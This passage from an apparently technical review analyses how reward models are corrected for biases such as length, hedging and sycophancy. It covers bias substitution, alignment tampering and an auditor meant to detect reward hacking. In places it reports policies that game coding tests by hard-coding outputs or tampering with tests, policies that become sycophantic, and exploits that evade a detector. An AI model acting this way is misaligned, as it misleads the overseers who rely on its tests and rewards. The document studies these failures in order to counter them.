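The models' scores also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. DeBERTa favoured the last option. With the options written out in a sentence, its accuracy on maths questions was 37.2 points higher when the correct option came last than when it came first, and the projection reduced this gap to 8.7 points. The newer models favoured the first option, and the projection reduced their bias less. Skywork-Llama's gap on the same questions fell from 24.3 points to 19.1.

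### Why sycophancy resists

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a line to each question with an answer proposed by the user. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the proposal. When the proposed answer was wrong, the models favoured it in 24 per cent (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63 per cent (DeBERTa) of cases.

They then projected out the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. The table gives unweighted average percentages over the four sets of questions. "Misled" means the model could choose the right answer on its own but chose a wrong one when the user proposed it. "Helped" means the model couldn't choose the right answer on its own but did when the user proposed it.

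| Reward model | Misled: before | Misled: after | Helped: before | Helped: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 | 64 | 44 | 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 46 | 35 | 47 | 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 26 | 18 | 44 | 26 |
| AllenAI (8B) | 52 | 50 | 82 | 28 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 29 | 24 | 39 | 27 |

Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The AllenAI model lost most of its ability to use correct proposals from users, but incorrect ones still misled it almost as easily. The direction represents agreement in general, and a user's proposal is useful evidence when the reward model can't identify the answer on its own. To remove only the harmful agreement, the head would need a direction that separates agreeing with a wrong user from agreeing with a right one.

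That direction is weak or missing. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of agreement, and their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A linear head can't make a distinction that no linear classifier can make, so editing the head alone would not fix this kind of sycophancy. A repair would have to change earlier layers or the training data.

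They also use these classifiers to divide biases into simple ones, which a projection can fix, and complex ones, which it can't. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.64 and 1.00 for length, hedging and position. The comparison is uneven, though. The length classifier separates long answers from short ones, and an equivalent test for sycophancy would separate agreement from disagreement, which is probably easy.

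### Writing style

Their other "complex" bias is a sensitivity to the styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability it assigns to a response than the other nine typically do. They compared this with the reward models' scores on 4,800 responses. The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in size. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

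This may not be a bias, because the analysis doesn't hold quality constant. Qwen2.5 7B may assign higher probability to good responses than weaker models do. The reward models also didn't consistently favour their own base model, with correlations of 0.19 for Skywork-Llama and −0.05 for the smaller Skywork-Qwen.

Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't eliminate the sensitivity because style is entangled with content, but they don't report trying it. There is some reason to try, because their classifiers' AUC for style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 after they removed one direction, much as it did for the biases they call simple.

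### The cost in general accuracy

Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after the length projection and didn't change after the hedging projection. Removing several directions at once also lowered it to 69.3. Among recent models, the AllenAI model lost the most, 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the projections do no significant harm. Their test allows a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread between the five best models on the leaderboard, so the small measured losses are more reassuring than the test result.

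### Editing the head along several directions

Since the projection is equivalent to editing the head, a developer can remove a set of directions by changing w once. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) do this in *HARVE*, using directions taken from a reward model's mistakes. They also built RewardHackBench, the benchmark He and colleagues used to test their retrained models.

RewardHackBench has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one. For 784 of the pairs, two New York lawyers prepared questions and good answers about law and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping nearly the same length. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of legal tests, and dropped caveats such as "generally". The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and cover general topics.

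The eight reward models tested preferred the good response in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs. Some did much worse when the bad response left out caveats. GRM (3B) preferred the properly cautious response in only 21.4 per cent of these pairs and FsfairX in 40 per cent, which is consistent with the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

For each reward model, Liu, Bo and colleagues picked the three or four legal flaws it handled worst. From up to 20 training pairs per flaw, they kept those in which the hacked response scored higher, sometimes only three. They averaged the differences between hacked and good hidden states to get a direction v for each flaw. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, the new head is

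w′ = w − αUUᵀw

With one direction, this is the same formula as before.

Along each v, the new head's sensitivity is again (1 − α)(w·v). w·v is always positive because Liu, Bo and colleagues used only pairs that the reward model got wrong, though they treat the positive alignment as evidence that these pairs reveal what the model rewards. At α = 1, the hacked and good responses in those pairs score the same on average, and scoring the good ones higher requires a larger α. All eight chosen values of α are above 1, so *HARVE* replaces the preference with a penalty.

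The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good response scored higher, before and after the edit. RM-Bench Hard is a separate benchmark in which the correct response has a plainer style than the incorrect one.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other categories | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
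| GRM (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

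The gain on targeted flaws averages 24 points, which is impressive for so few examples. Fine-tuning on the same benchmark examples gained about 7 points at best, but it used fewer than 1,000 training pairs and kept the head frozen, so fine-tuning couldn't make the change that *HARVE* makes. Accuracy in the other categories fell in three models, although the paper's text reports an improvement in all eight. RM-Mistral accounts for about half of the average gain on RM-Bench Hard. Liu, Bo and colleagues also used RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test.

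To find out what the directions contain, they separated each one into a general style component and a remainder. Removing the style component lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that hacking arises from interacting directions, but directions can't interact in a linear head, because their contributions to the score add up. The pattern can arise without interaction because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose style and the remainder each give the hacked response a 1.5-point advantage over the other response, and its content gives it a 1-point disadvantage. Removing either component leaves the hacked response ahead by 0.5, and removing both puts it behind by 1.

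### Neurons instead of directions

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that selects neurons whose activation at the last token correlates with one of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so that its activation no longer varies between responses. This affects 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter GRM and under 0.1 per cent in FsfairX, mostly in early layers.

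The effects are small. When GRM labelled new preference data, the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer response fell from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent. For FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63 per cent. CIRM selects neurons by correlation, so the score may not depend on the neurons it fixes. Other neurons may also carry the same information to later layers. Editing the head avoids this problem because no later layer can restore what the edit removes.

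Shinoda and colleagues also tested two length corrections, and the results help in judging all these methods. Besides the Hard part, RM-Bench has an Easy part, in which the correct response has the more elaborate style. These are the accuracies for FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
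| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Huang and colleagues' fitted curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

The fitted curve gains 30 points on Hard and loses 29 on Easy. It has replaced a preference for elaborate responses with a preference for plain ones. This would look like a large improvement if only the Hard results were reported, and *HARVE* reports RM-Bench results only for the Hard part.

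### Choosing edits for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits only the head, so the same concern applies. It trains a network like a sparse autoencoder on about 54,000 Skywork comparisons and reserves one feature for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Training pushes each feature to track a measurable signal, such as word count, and in most cases to move in the right direction when a language model rewrites a response to have more or less of the attribute. Another feature absorbs changes that all the rewrites share.

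If z is the activation of one of these features, the direction to remove is its covariance with the hidden state, C = Cov(h, z). For an attribute that is either present or absent, C is a constant multiple of the difference of means, so this method extends the earlier probe to attributes that vary in degree. Removing C at full strength makes w′·C = 0, so Cov(w′·h, z) = 0 and the new score no longer correlates with the feature on the data used to compute C.

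For each new dataset, *BiasReducer* ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the score and how much each edit would change it. It then applies either one edit or up to four, without using data on which responses people preferred. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | Best fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
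| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The largest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built from human votes. They kept only pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100 per cent, so overcorrection wouldn't lower the score. They do limit the damage elsewhere by rejecting any edit that lowers accuracy on held-out Skywork comparisons by more than 2 points.

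### Does removal prove that the model used the direction?

A successful probe shows only that information is present, so researchers often treat removing that information as the test of whether the output depends on it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) takes this approach.

The test is unnecessary just before a linear head, because the score depends on a direction whenever w·p isn't zero, and anyone with the weights can calculate that. But the direction may not represent the property it is named after. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes how this can happen. If a property correlates with quality in the probe's training data, the probe may learn features of quality. In the extreme case, the first projection damages those features and leaves the property's own features untouched. Fein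 and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing answers to the same question that match in correctness. *BiasReducer* estimates its directions on ordinary responses, where longer ones may also be more complete.

The *BiasReducer* experiments show that a direction's effect can have little to do with the attribute it is named after. For the same attributes, Liu, Miao and colleagues tried each feature's decoder direction, which researchers normally take to represent the feature. The average gain on each benchmark was about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points for the covariance directions. They also tried features from an autoencoder trained without any information about the attributes. These features matched the attributes only about half as well and usually gave smaller gains, but on GRM (3B) a single edit based on them gained 9.1 points on RM-Bench Hard, compared with 4.0 for the properly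 trained features. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed the intended bias.

An ordinary random direction is a poor control for the probe. It hardly overlaps with w, so projecting it out changes almost nothing, and any probe would look specific by comparison. A fairer control would use random directions that overlap with w as much as the probe does.

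## What a policy exploits when one bias is corrected

The overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022), which Aouad and colleagues repeated in 2026, measure quality as a single number, so they don't show which features a policy exploits or what happens to the other features when a developer corrects one of them.

Rewarding fewer things doesn't solve the problem in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. It shows that leaving terms out of a reward usually doesn't make it unhackable with respect to the full reward. If a policy can mix its responses in any proportions, two rewards that disagree at all are hackable unless one of them is constant. This proves that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it.

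### A simple model of the shift

We describe each response by a list of features φ, such as correctness, length and formatting. We assume that under the starting policy these features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. We also assume that the reward is linear, r = w·φ. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup for its theoretical examples.

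The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), so the density of φ becomes proportional to

exp(−½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + w·φ/β)

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian with the same covariance and a new mean:

shift in the features = Σw/β

KL cost = wᵀΣw / 2β²

To predict the shift, we therefore need to know the reward weights w, the starting policy's variation Σ, and the optimisation pressure, set by β. Studying a reward model can reveal w, but Σ depends on the policy.

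In this example with invented numbers, three features each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Correctness is uncorrelated with the other two. The table shows what happens when a developer sets the length weight to zero, which is the aim of projecting out a length direction. Shifts are in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length and formatting | Length weight | β | Correctness shift | Length shift | Formatting shift | KL cost |
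|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If formatting and length have a correlation of 0.6, responses still get longer after the correction, because the reward model still rewards formatting and formatted responses tend to be longer. Keeping length constant would require penalising it with a weight of −0.3.

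With no correlation, length stops shifting. At the old β, the KL divergence would fall from 1.5 to 1.0 nats because the score varies less. A developer who lowers β to restore the old KL divergence raises the formatting shift from 1.0 to 1.22. Correctness rises by the same amount, so some of the extra optimisation is useful.

When length and formatting have a correlation of −0.6, removing the reward for length increases the formatting shift from 0.4 to 1.0, even though β and the formatting weight stay the same. The reward for length had been reducing formatting because longer responses tended to have less of it.

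Each feature's entry in Σw is its covariance with the score. Under weak optimisation, any feature's average starts to move in proportion to that covariance, even if the features are not Gaussian and the reward is not linear. This makes the naive comparison of existing responses, which Reber and colleagues warn against, useful for predicting how a policy's responses will change. The comparison mixes in everything that accompanies an attribute, but those accompanying features also change in the policy's responses. The researcher should use the starting policy's own responses and compare only responses to the same prompt.

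### Where the model breaks

In this model, any linear measure of true quality changes in proportion to 1/β, so it either keeps rising or keeps falling as β decreases. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose and then fell, so something nonlinear must have caused the turn.

Lamparth and colleagues work out one nonlinear case by adding γ times the square of the targeted feature to the reward. This multiplies the correction's side effects on other features by 1/(1 − 2γ/β). When γ = 0.4, this factor is 1.25 at β = 4 and 5 at β = 1, and at β = 0.8 or below there is no optimum because the reward grows too fast for the KL penalty to offset it.

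When the reward is nonlinear, the correction also depends on the data used to fit it. In another of their examples, the reward model's apparent weight on the targeted feature is 1.0 when measured on typical responses, but −1.4 when measured on responses that average 1.5 standard deviations below typical on that feature. If the feature were length, a developer who fitted the correction to those short responses would increase the reward for length.

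Strong optimisation causes a further problem even when the fit is good. After length shifts by 1.6 standard deviations, the average response is longer than about 95 per cent of the starting policy's responses. A sample from the starting policy contains few responses that long, so it provides little evidence of how the reward model scores them or how their features vary together.

### Corrections that pass their tests

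Lamparth and colleagues use "reward bias substitution" for a correction that shifts another spurious feature without improving true quality. They classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | contaminated success |
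| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, such as the one in *RewardBench*. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every response. Their proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same. In the three-feature example, suppose that length correlates with correctness at −0.5 in one starting policy and at +0.5 in another. Deleting the length weight raises the correctness shift by 0.5 in the first policy and lowers it by 0.5 in the second. The test results are identical because the two cases differ only in the starting policy's correlation, which doesn't affect scores on a fixed set of responses.

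The proof assumes that the test responses come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a researcher can estimate what training will do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses the starting policy rarely gives.

They also prove that measurements on the trained policies are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which is nearly true by definition because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, a developer still needs a good measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features to track.

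To demonstrate substitution in real training, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response, and did four runs at each λ setting of 0, 4 and 8.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
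| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

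Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The Gaussian model suggests a simpler mechanism. Hedging takes words, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident, and a length penalty would raise confidence even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. The runs differ only in the length penalty, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The loss of accuracy, which is much larger than the rise in confidence, may also have a separate cause. The policy might answer quiz questions better when it has room to recall related facts.

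The experiment also tests a penalty of fixed size rather than the removal of a measured bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already undervalues correct but wordy maths solutions, so the penalty may have strengthened an existing bias against length.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, though there was no clear sign of this in the GRPO runs. When the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and wrote their explanation separately, the verdict was not reliably linked to length.

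### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections, using best-of-n selection on five reward models. One was the projection method from *One Bias After Another*, which three of them had helped develop. The other was Huang and colleagues' fitted curve, which nearly eliminates the correlation between score and length across all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the curve left all four newer models with a negative correlation on general instructions, which was stronger than the original correlation in three of them. On school maths, all five models ended with a positive correlation, which was stronger than before in the four newer ones.

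The effects on quality were mixed. On general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others. Maths accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. These results show that a correction can pass a pooled test and still reduce quality. They don't show substitution, because the re-test didn't measure other spurious features.

The same measurement is missing from the wider literature. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success:

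- Five had true quality falling in at least one setting, counting the two in the re-test.
- Twelve reported better quality from the resulting policy but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features.
- Thirteen didn't measure the change in the policy's quality at all.

Many of these corrections may still work.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend evaluating a corrected reward model by using it for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They say developers should then report true quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because a smaller spread has the same effect as a larger β. In the Gaussian model, restoring the original spread restores the original KL divergence.

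If quality falls, they suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves at some lower strength, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried information about quality that the reward model needs. These tests are still necessary after correcting several biases at once, because a policy can shift along a feature that the correction left out.

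### A bias that comes with better answers

Training can amplify a bias even if the reward model doesn't favour it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give two kinds of response to prompts containing the words "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the rest were poor answers that didn't mention it. They call the result alignment tampering because the policy's own responses distort the preference data used to train it. Despite the name, the mechanism requires only the correlation between the keyword and quality, not intent.

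GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and each prompt's best and worst responses became a training pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.2 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1 per cent. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1 against 1.3 per cent. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so a preference for the keyword itself doesn't explain the imbalance in its pairs.

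The reward model trained on these pairs gave the higher score to the response with "AI" in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs. Hahm and colleagues then optimised the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and separately with DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs. Both raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19 per cent to 100 per cent. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. The same approach amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements about self-preservation.

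The trigger phrase isn't essential. In a version that mixed the two kinds of response on all prompts, the keyword "AI" appeared in 45.4 per cent of single responses, 65.0 per cent of best-of-2 selections and 97.2 per cent of best-of-16 selections. If the keyword was about equally common in single responses to every prompt, the best-of-2 figure implies that the reward model scored the response with "AI" higher in roughly 90 per cent of pairs where only one had it.

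Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-n selection with four independent reward models, including SARM and a newer Skywork model. In matched pairs, all four scored the response without "AI" higher. Yet selection with each model still favored responses containing the keyword as n increased, because those responses were the better answers. In the Gaussian model, the keyword had a negative weight but a positive covariance with the score. A naive comparison of the policy's own responses would have revealed the problem, which a test with minimal pairs would have missed for all four reward models.

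Two further experiments support this explanation. Best-of-16 selection raised the share of responses with "AI" from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when they were only slightly better than the responses without it, but didn't raise the share when the two kinds were about equally good.

Hahm and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward model from that of the policy. They took two ordinary models, in which the keyword was not linked to quality, and trained them against reward models built from the distorted data. At the checkpoint with the best quality, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in the Qwen3 model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the Llama model. A biased reward model can therefore spread the bias on its own, but the increase was far smaller than in the policy that had the correlation itself. This comparison is rough because the base models and stopping points differ.

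Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist reward hacking also failed to separate the keyword from quality. InfoRM, described earlier, uses an information bottleneck, RRM adds comparisons with responses written for other prompts, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models. The win rate in the table is against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| PPO with | Highest share mentioning "AI" | Win rate reached |
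|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.90 |

InfoRM and RRM may have limited the bias only by limiting optimisation. Comparing all three at the same win rate would show whether InfoRM and RRM did anything more. Hahm and colleagues also tried collecting new preference data from the trained policy and repeating the process. By the fifth round the bias was growing much more slowly, but quality was also improving much more slowly.

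Some of this trade-off comes from the set-up, because the starting policy rarely gives good answers without the keyword. Best-of-n selection can only choose from the answers sampled, so even a perfect judge of quality would tend to pick ones with the keyword. Penalising the keyword would help, but someone would first have to discover the bias. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built in the correlation between the keyword and good answers, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one as strong.

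### Predicting the damage before training

Nadaf proposes predicting, before training a policy, which aspect of quality it will sacrifice. His software calculates a "distortion index" for each quality dimension, such as accuracy or safety, from how well a set of probes can detect differences in it. A high index means the evaluation covers the dimension poorly, and he expects optimisation to exploit the gap.

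The idea comes from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, who adapt an economic theory of employees whose pay depends on only part of their job. In their model, a policy divides a fixed budget of effort among the quality dimensions. Their index for a dimension is

D = λ·(reward weight / true value) + (1 − λ)

Here λ is the degree to which the score, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the policy's behaviour. With λ = 0.8, a dimension has D = 1.8 if the reward model gives it twice its true weight, 0.6 if it gives it half, and 0.2 if it gives it none. A low D indicates neglect, so Nadaf's index runs in the opposite direction.

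Wang and Huang prove that a policy puts too little effort, or at best the right amount, into the dimensions the reward model ignores. They also claim that it puts too much into any dimension with D above 1, but this isn't generally true, because the dimensions compete for the same budget. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have D values of 1.1, 5 and 0.2, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Effort is then proportional to D², so the dimension with D = 1.1 gets about 5 per cent of the budget when it should get a third.

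Calculating D also requires more than the reward model. Wang and Huang suggest differentiating the reward model to measure the reward weights, and asking experts or users for the true values. Estimating λ requires comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. Nadaf's version avoids these requirements by measuring only coverage. But poor coverage indicates neglect, whereas many familiar kinds of reward hacking involve features that the reward model detects and overvalues, such as flattery.

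Both versions also leave out correlations between dimensions. Wang and Huang assume that effort on one dimension affects only that dimension. Their model therefore can't represent Hahm and colleagues' policy, in which selecting for quality also selects for the keyword.

Nadaf suggests testing his index by leaving one quality dimension out of a reward model's evaluation, calculating the index, and training a policy with PPO to see whether that dimension gets worse. He had not run the experiment when he published the proposal. He also suggests editing the reward head to suppress a concept such as agreement and checking whether the change carries over to a trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues' results are a reason to track other features in that experiment.

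The proposed test of the index would be fairly easy to pass, because the experimenter knows in advance which dimension is missing. A harder version would use two runs, each leaving out a different dimension. In the starting policy's responses, one omitted dimension would correlate positively with the features the reward model still favours, and the other negatively. The index should flag both, but the Gaussian model predicts that only the negatively correlated dimension will get worse.

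## Detecting and forecasting reward hacking

Reward weights can predict a policy's shifts only in features that someone thought to measure. Three methods from 2026 look for signs of hacking itself. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) examines the reward model's activations, PRIME examines the policy, and SimHack extrapolates from training runs that use less compute. Only ARA involves a learned reward model; in the other two, a test suite grades the policy's code.

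### A classifier on the reward model's last hidden state

A reward model can give two responses the same score even when their hidden states differ in directions that the reward head ignores. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use those directions to detect reward hacking. They freeze a reward model and train a second network, the auditor, on the model's last hidden state h. The auditor outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is really good and not an exploit.

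The good training examples are preferred responses from the preference data, checked against a separate measure of quality for each task. The bad examples come from a language model trained to get high scores while avoiding detection by the auditor. The two networks train in alternation, so the auditor keeps training on new exploits.

Some of that model's high-scoring responses are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues have to choose which ones to use as bad examples. They compare each new response with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt:

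G = (new score − preferred score) / |preferred score − rejected score|, or 0 if this is negative

C = cosine of the angle between h(preferred) − h(rejected) and h(new) − h(rejected)

S = (1 − C)·G

A response has a high S if it outscores the preferred response by moving in a direction unlike the human preference. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the new one 6, so that G = 1.5. If C = 0.9, S is only 0.15, but if C = 0.2, S is 1.2 and the response is a likely exploit.

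This rule can flag good responses and miss exploits. The preferred and rejected responses are not a minimal pair, and a new response may be better than both in some way that the pair doesn't show. An exploit can also lie along the preference direction. For example, if the preferred response happened to be longer, an absurdly long response may have a high C. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA can miss such exploits.

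In practice, the excess score matters more than the direction. The table shows how well auditors trained on different bad examples detect exploits. It also shows how often the policy is sycophantic or games its coding tests after training with each auditor.

| Bad examples chosen by | AUC | Sycophancy (%) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.74 | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Direction only | 0.70 | 41.0 | 25.8 |
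| Excess score only | 0.78 | 38.1 | 21.7 |
| Both (S) | 0.82 | 36.4 | 18.4 |
| The task's own quality measure | 0.80 | 37.2 | 19.8 |

### Scaling the reward

Once the auditor is trained, Beigi and colleagues freeze it and train a new policy on the reward

r·A^γ

where γ is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. They tested the auditor on 500 good responses and 500 exploits with nearly equal average scores (0.91 and 0.89). The average A was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the two groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

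Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by A^γ is risky because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If an exploit scores −3 and A^γ is 0.1, its reward rises to −0.3. Beigi and colleagues report scores close to 1 for good responses, so they probably rescaled them. Anyone using the method on raw scores would have to do the same.

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means that the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Fein and colleagues instead measured sycophancy in reward models. Code gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests.

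| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Retraining on ensemble disagreements | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on ARA's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
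| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

With the auditor, sycophancy stays near its starting level and the policy keeps almost all of the gain in helpfulness. Code gaming is two thirds less common than with ordinary PPO, but still almost five times as common as before training.

The most informative baseline retrains the reward model on the same exploits that the auditor learned from. Beigi and colleagues attribute ARA's lead over this baseline to the auditor working continuously, whereas retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the auditor is frozen during this stage too. Its output depends only on h, so r·A^γ is also a fixed reward, with a large nonlinear head in place of the linear one. A policy could learn to exploit that as well, and longer training runs would show whether it does.

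The detection figures may also overstate the auditor's accuracy. The good examples come from a dataset and the exploits from a trained language model, so the auditor could partly be recognising where a response came from. It can't be doing only that, or the policy's helpfulness would probably have suffered. The paper also reports error rates of 6.8 and 8.6 per cent for sycophancy among high-scoring responses. These imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82, so the error rates and the AUC must come from different test sets.

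Hacking learned on one task spread to others. Training the exploit-seeking model only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, and training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. Auditors trained on sycophancy also detected length exploits, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

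Even so, an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. This drop may not reflect transfer, because scaling down rewards almost at random also weakens optimisation, much as a larger KL coefficient (β) does. A KL penalty alone reduced gaming to 47.9 per cent in what seems to be the same model (Llama-2-7B).

### Asking the policy about its grader

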